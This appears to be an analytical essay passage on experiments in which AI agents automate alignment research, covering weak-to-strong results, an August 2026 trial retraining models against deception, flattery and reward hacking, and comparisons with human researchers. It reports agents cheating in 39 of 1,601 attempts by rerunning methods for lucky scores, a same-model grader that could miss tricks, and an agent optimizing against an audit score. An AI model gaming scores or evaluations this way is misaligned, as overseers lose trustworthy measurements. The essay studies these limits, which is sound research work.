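If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, then training on the weak model's labels has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Agents can try many methods and keep whichever recovers more of the gap. But the improvement that Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents found did not carry over to a production model. Their measurements were firm evidence about the models in the experiment, but only a forecast of how the method would perform on other models.

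The August 2026 trial by Chen, Wen and Kirchner covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each failure, the model retrained with the top method also outscored the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains lasted when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence that results carry over than the weak-to-strong trial produced.

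The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop their methods and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Unlike the agents, they couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result for each failure was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck accounts for some of their lead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

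Even a grade computed by a program can be lenient. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but their check could reliably detect only fairly large losses. All ten reported methods passed, although every one made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The count of cheating attempts depends on a model grader too. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported method. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, and the agents were running the same model. The count would omit any trick that Opus 4.8 failed to recognise as cheating.

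In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This test is closer than the main experiment to the real task of having an AI help align its successor, but it is weaker evidence because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the audit score itself, and 65% was its best acceptable result. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive long further training on other tasks.

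These trials show that agents can do useful alignment research when people have already decided what to measure. They don't test the judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as whether a benchmark captures the danger or whether a whole body of evidence justifies releasing a model. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people would still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score.

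The August trial could still help answer a narrower question about optimism. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system locked the text before anyone saw a result. Researchers could show these papers to people and models that don't know the scores, ask for the probability that each method beats the original model, and compare the answers with the results. That would give about 1,600 forecasts for AI-written research plans that were carried out, including those that failed.
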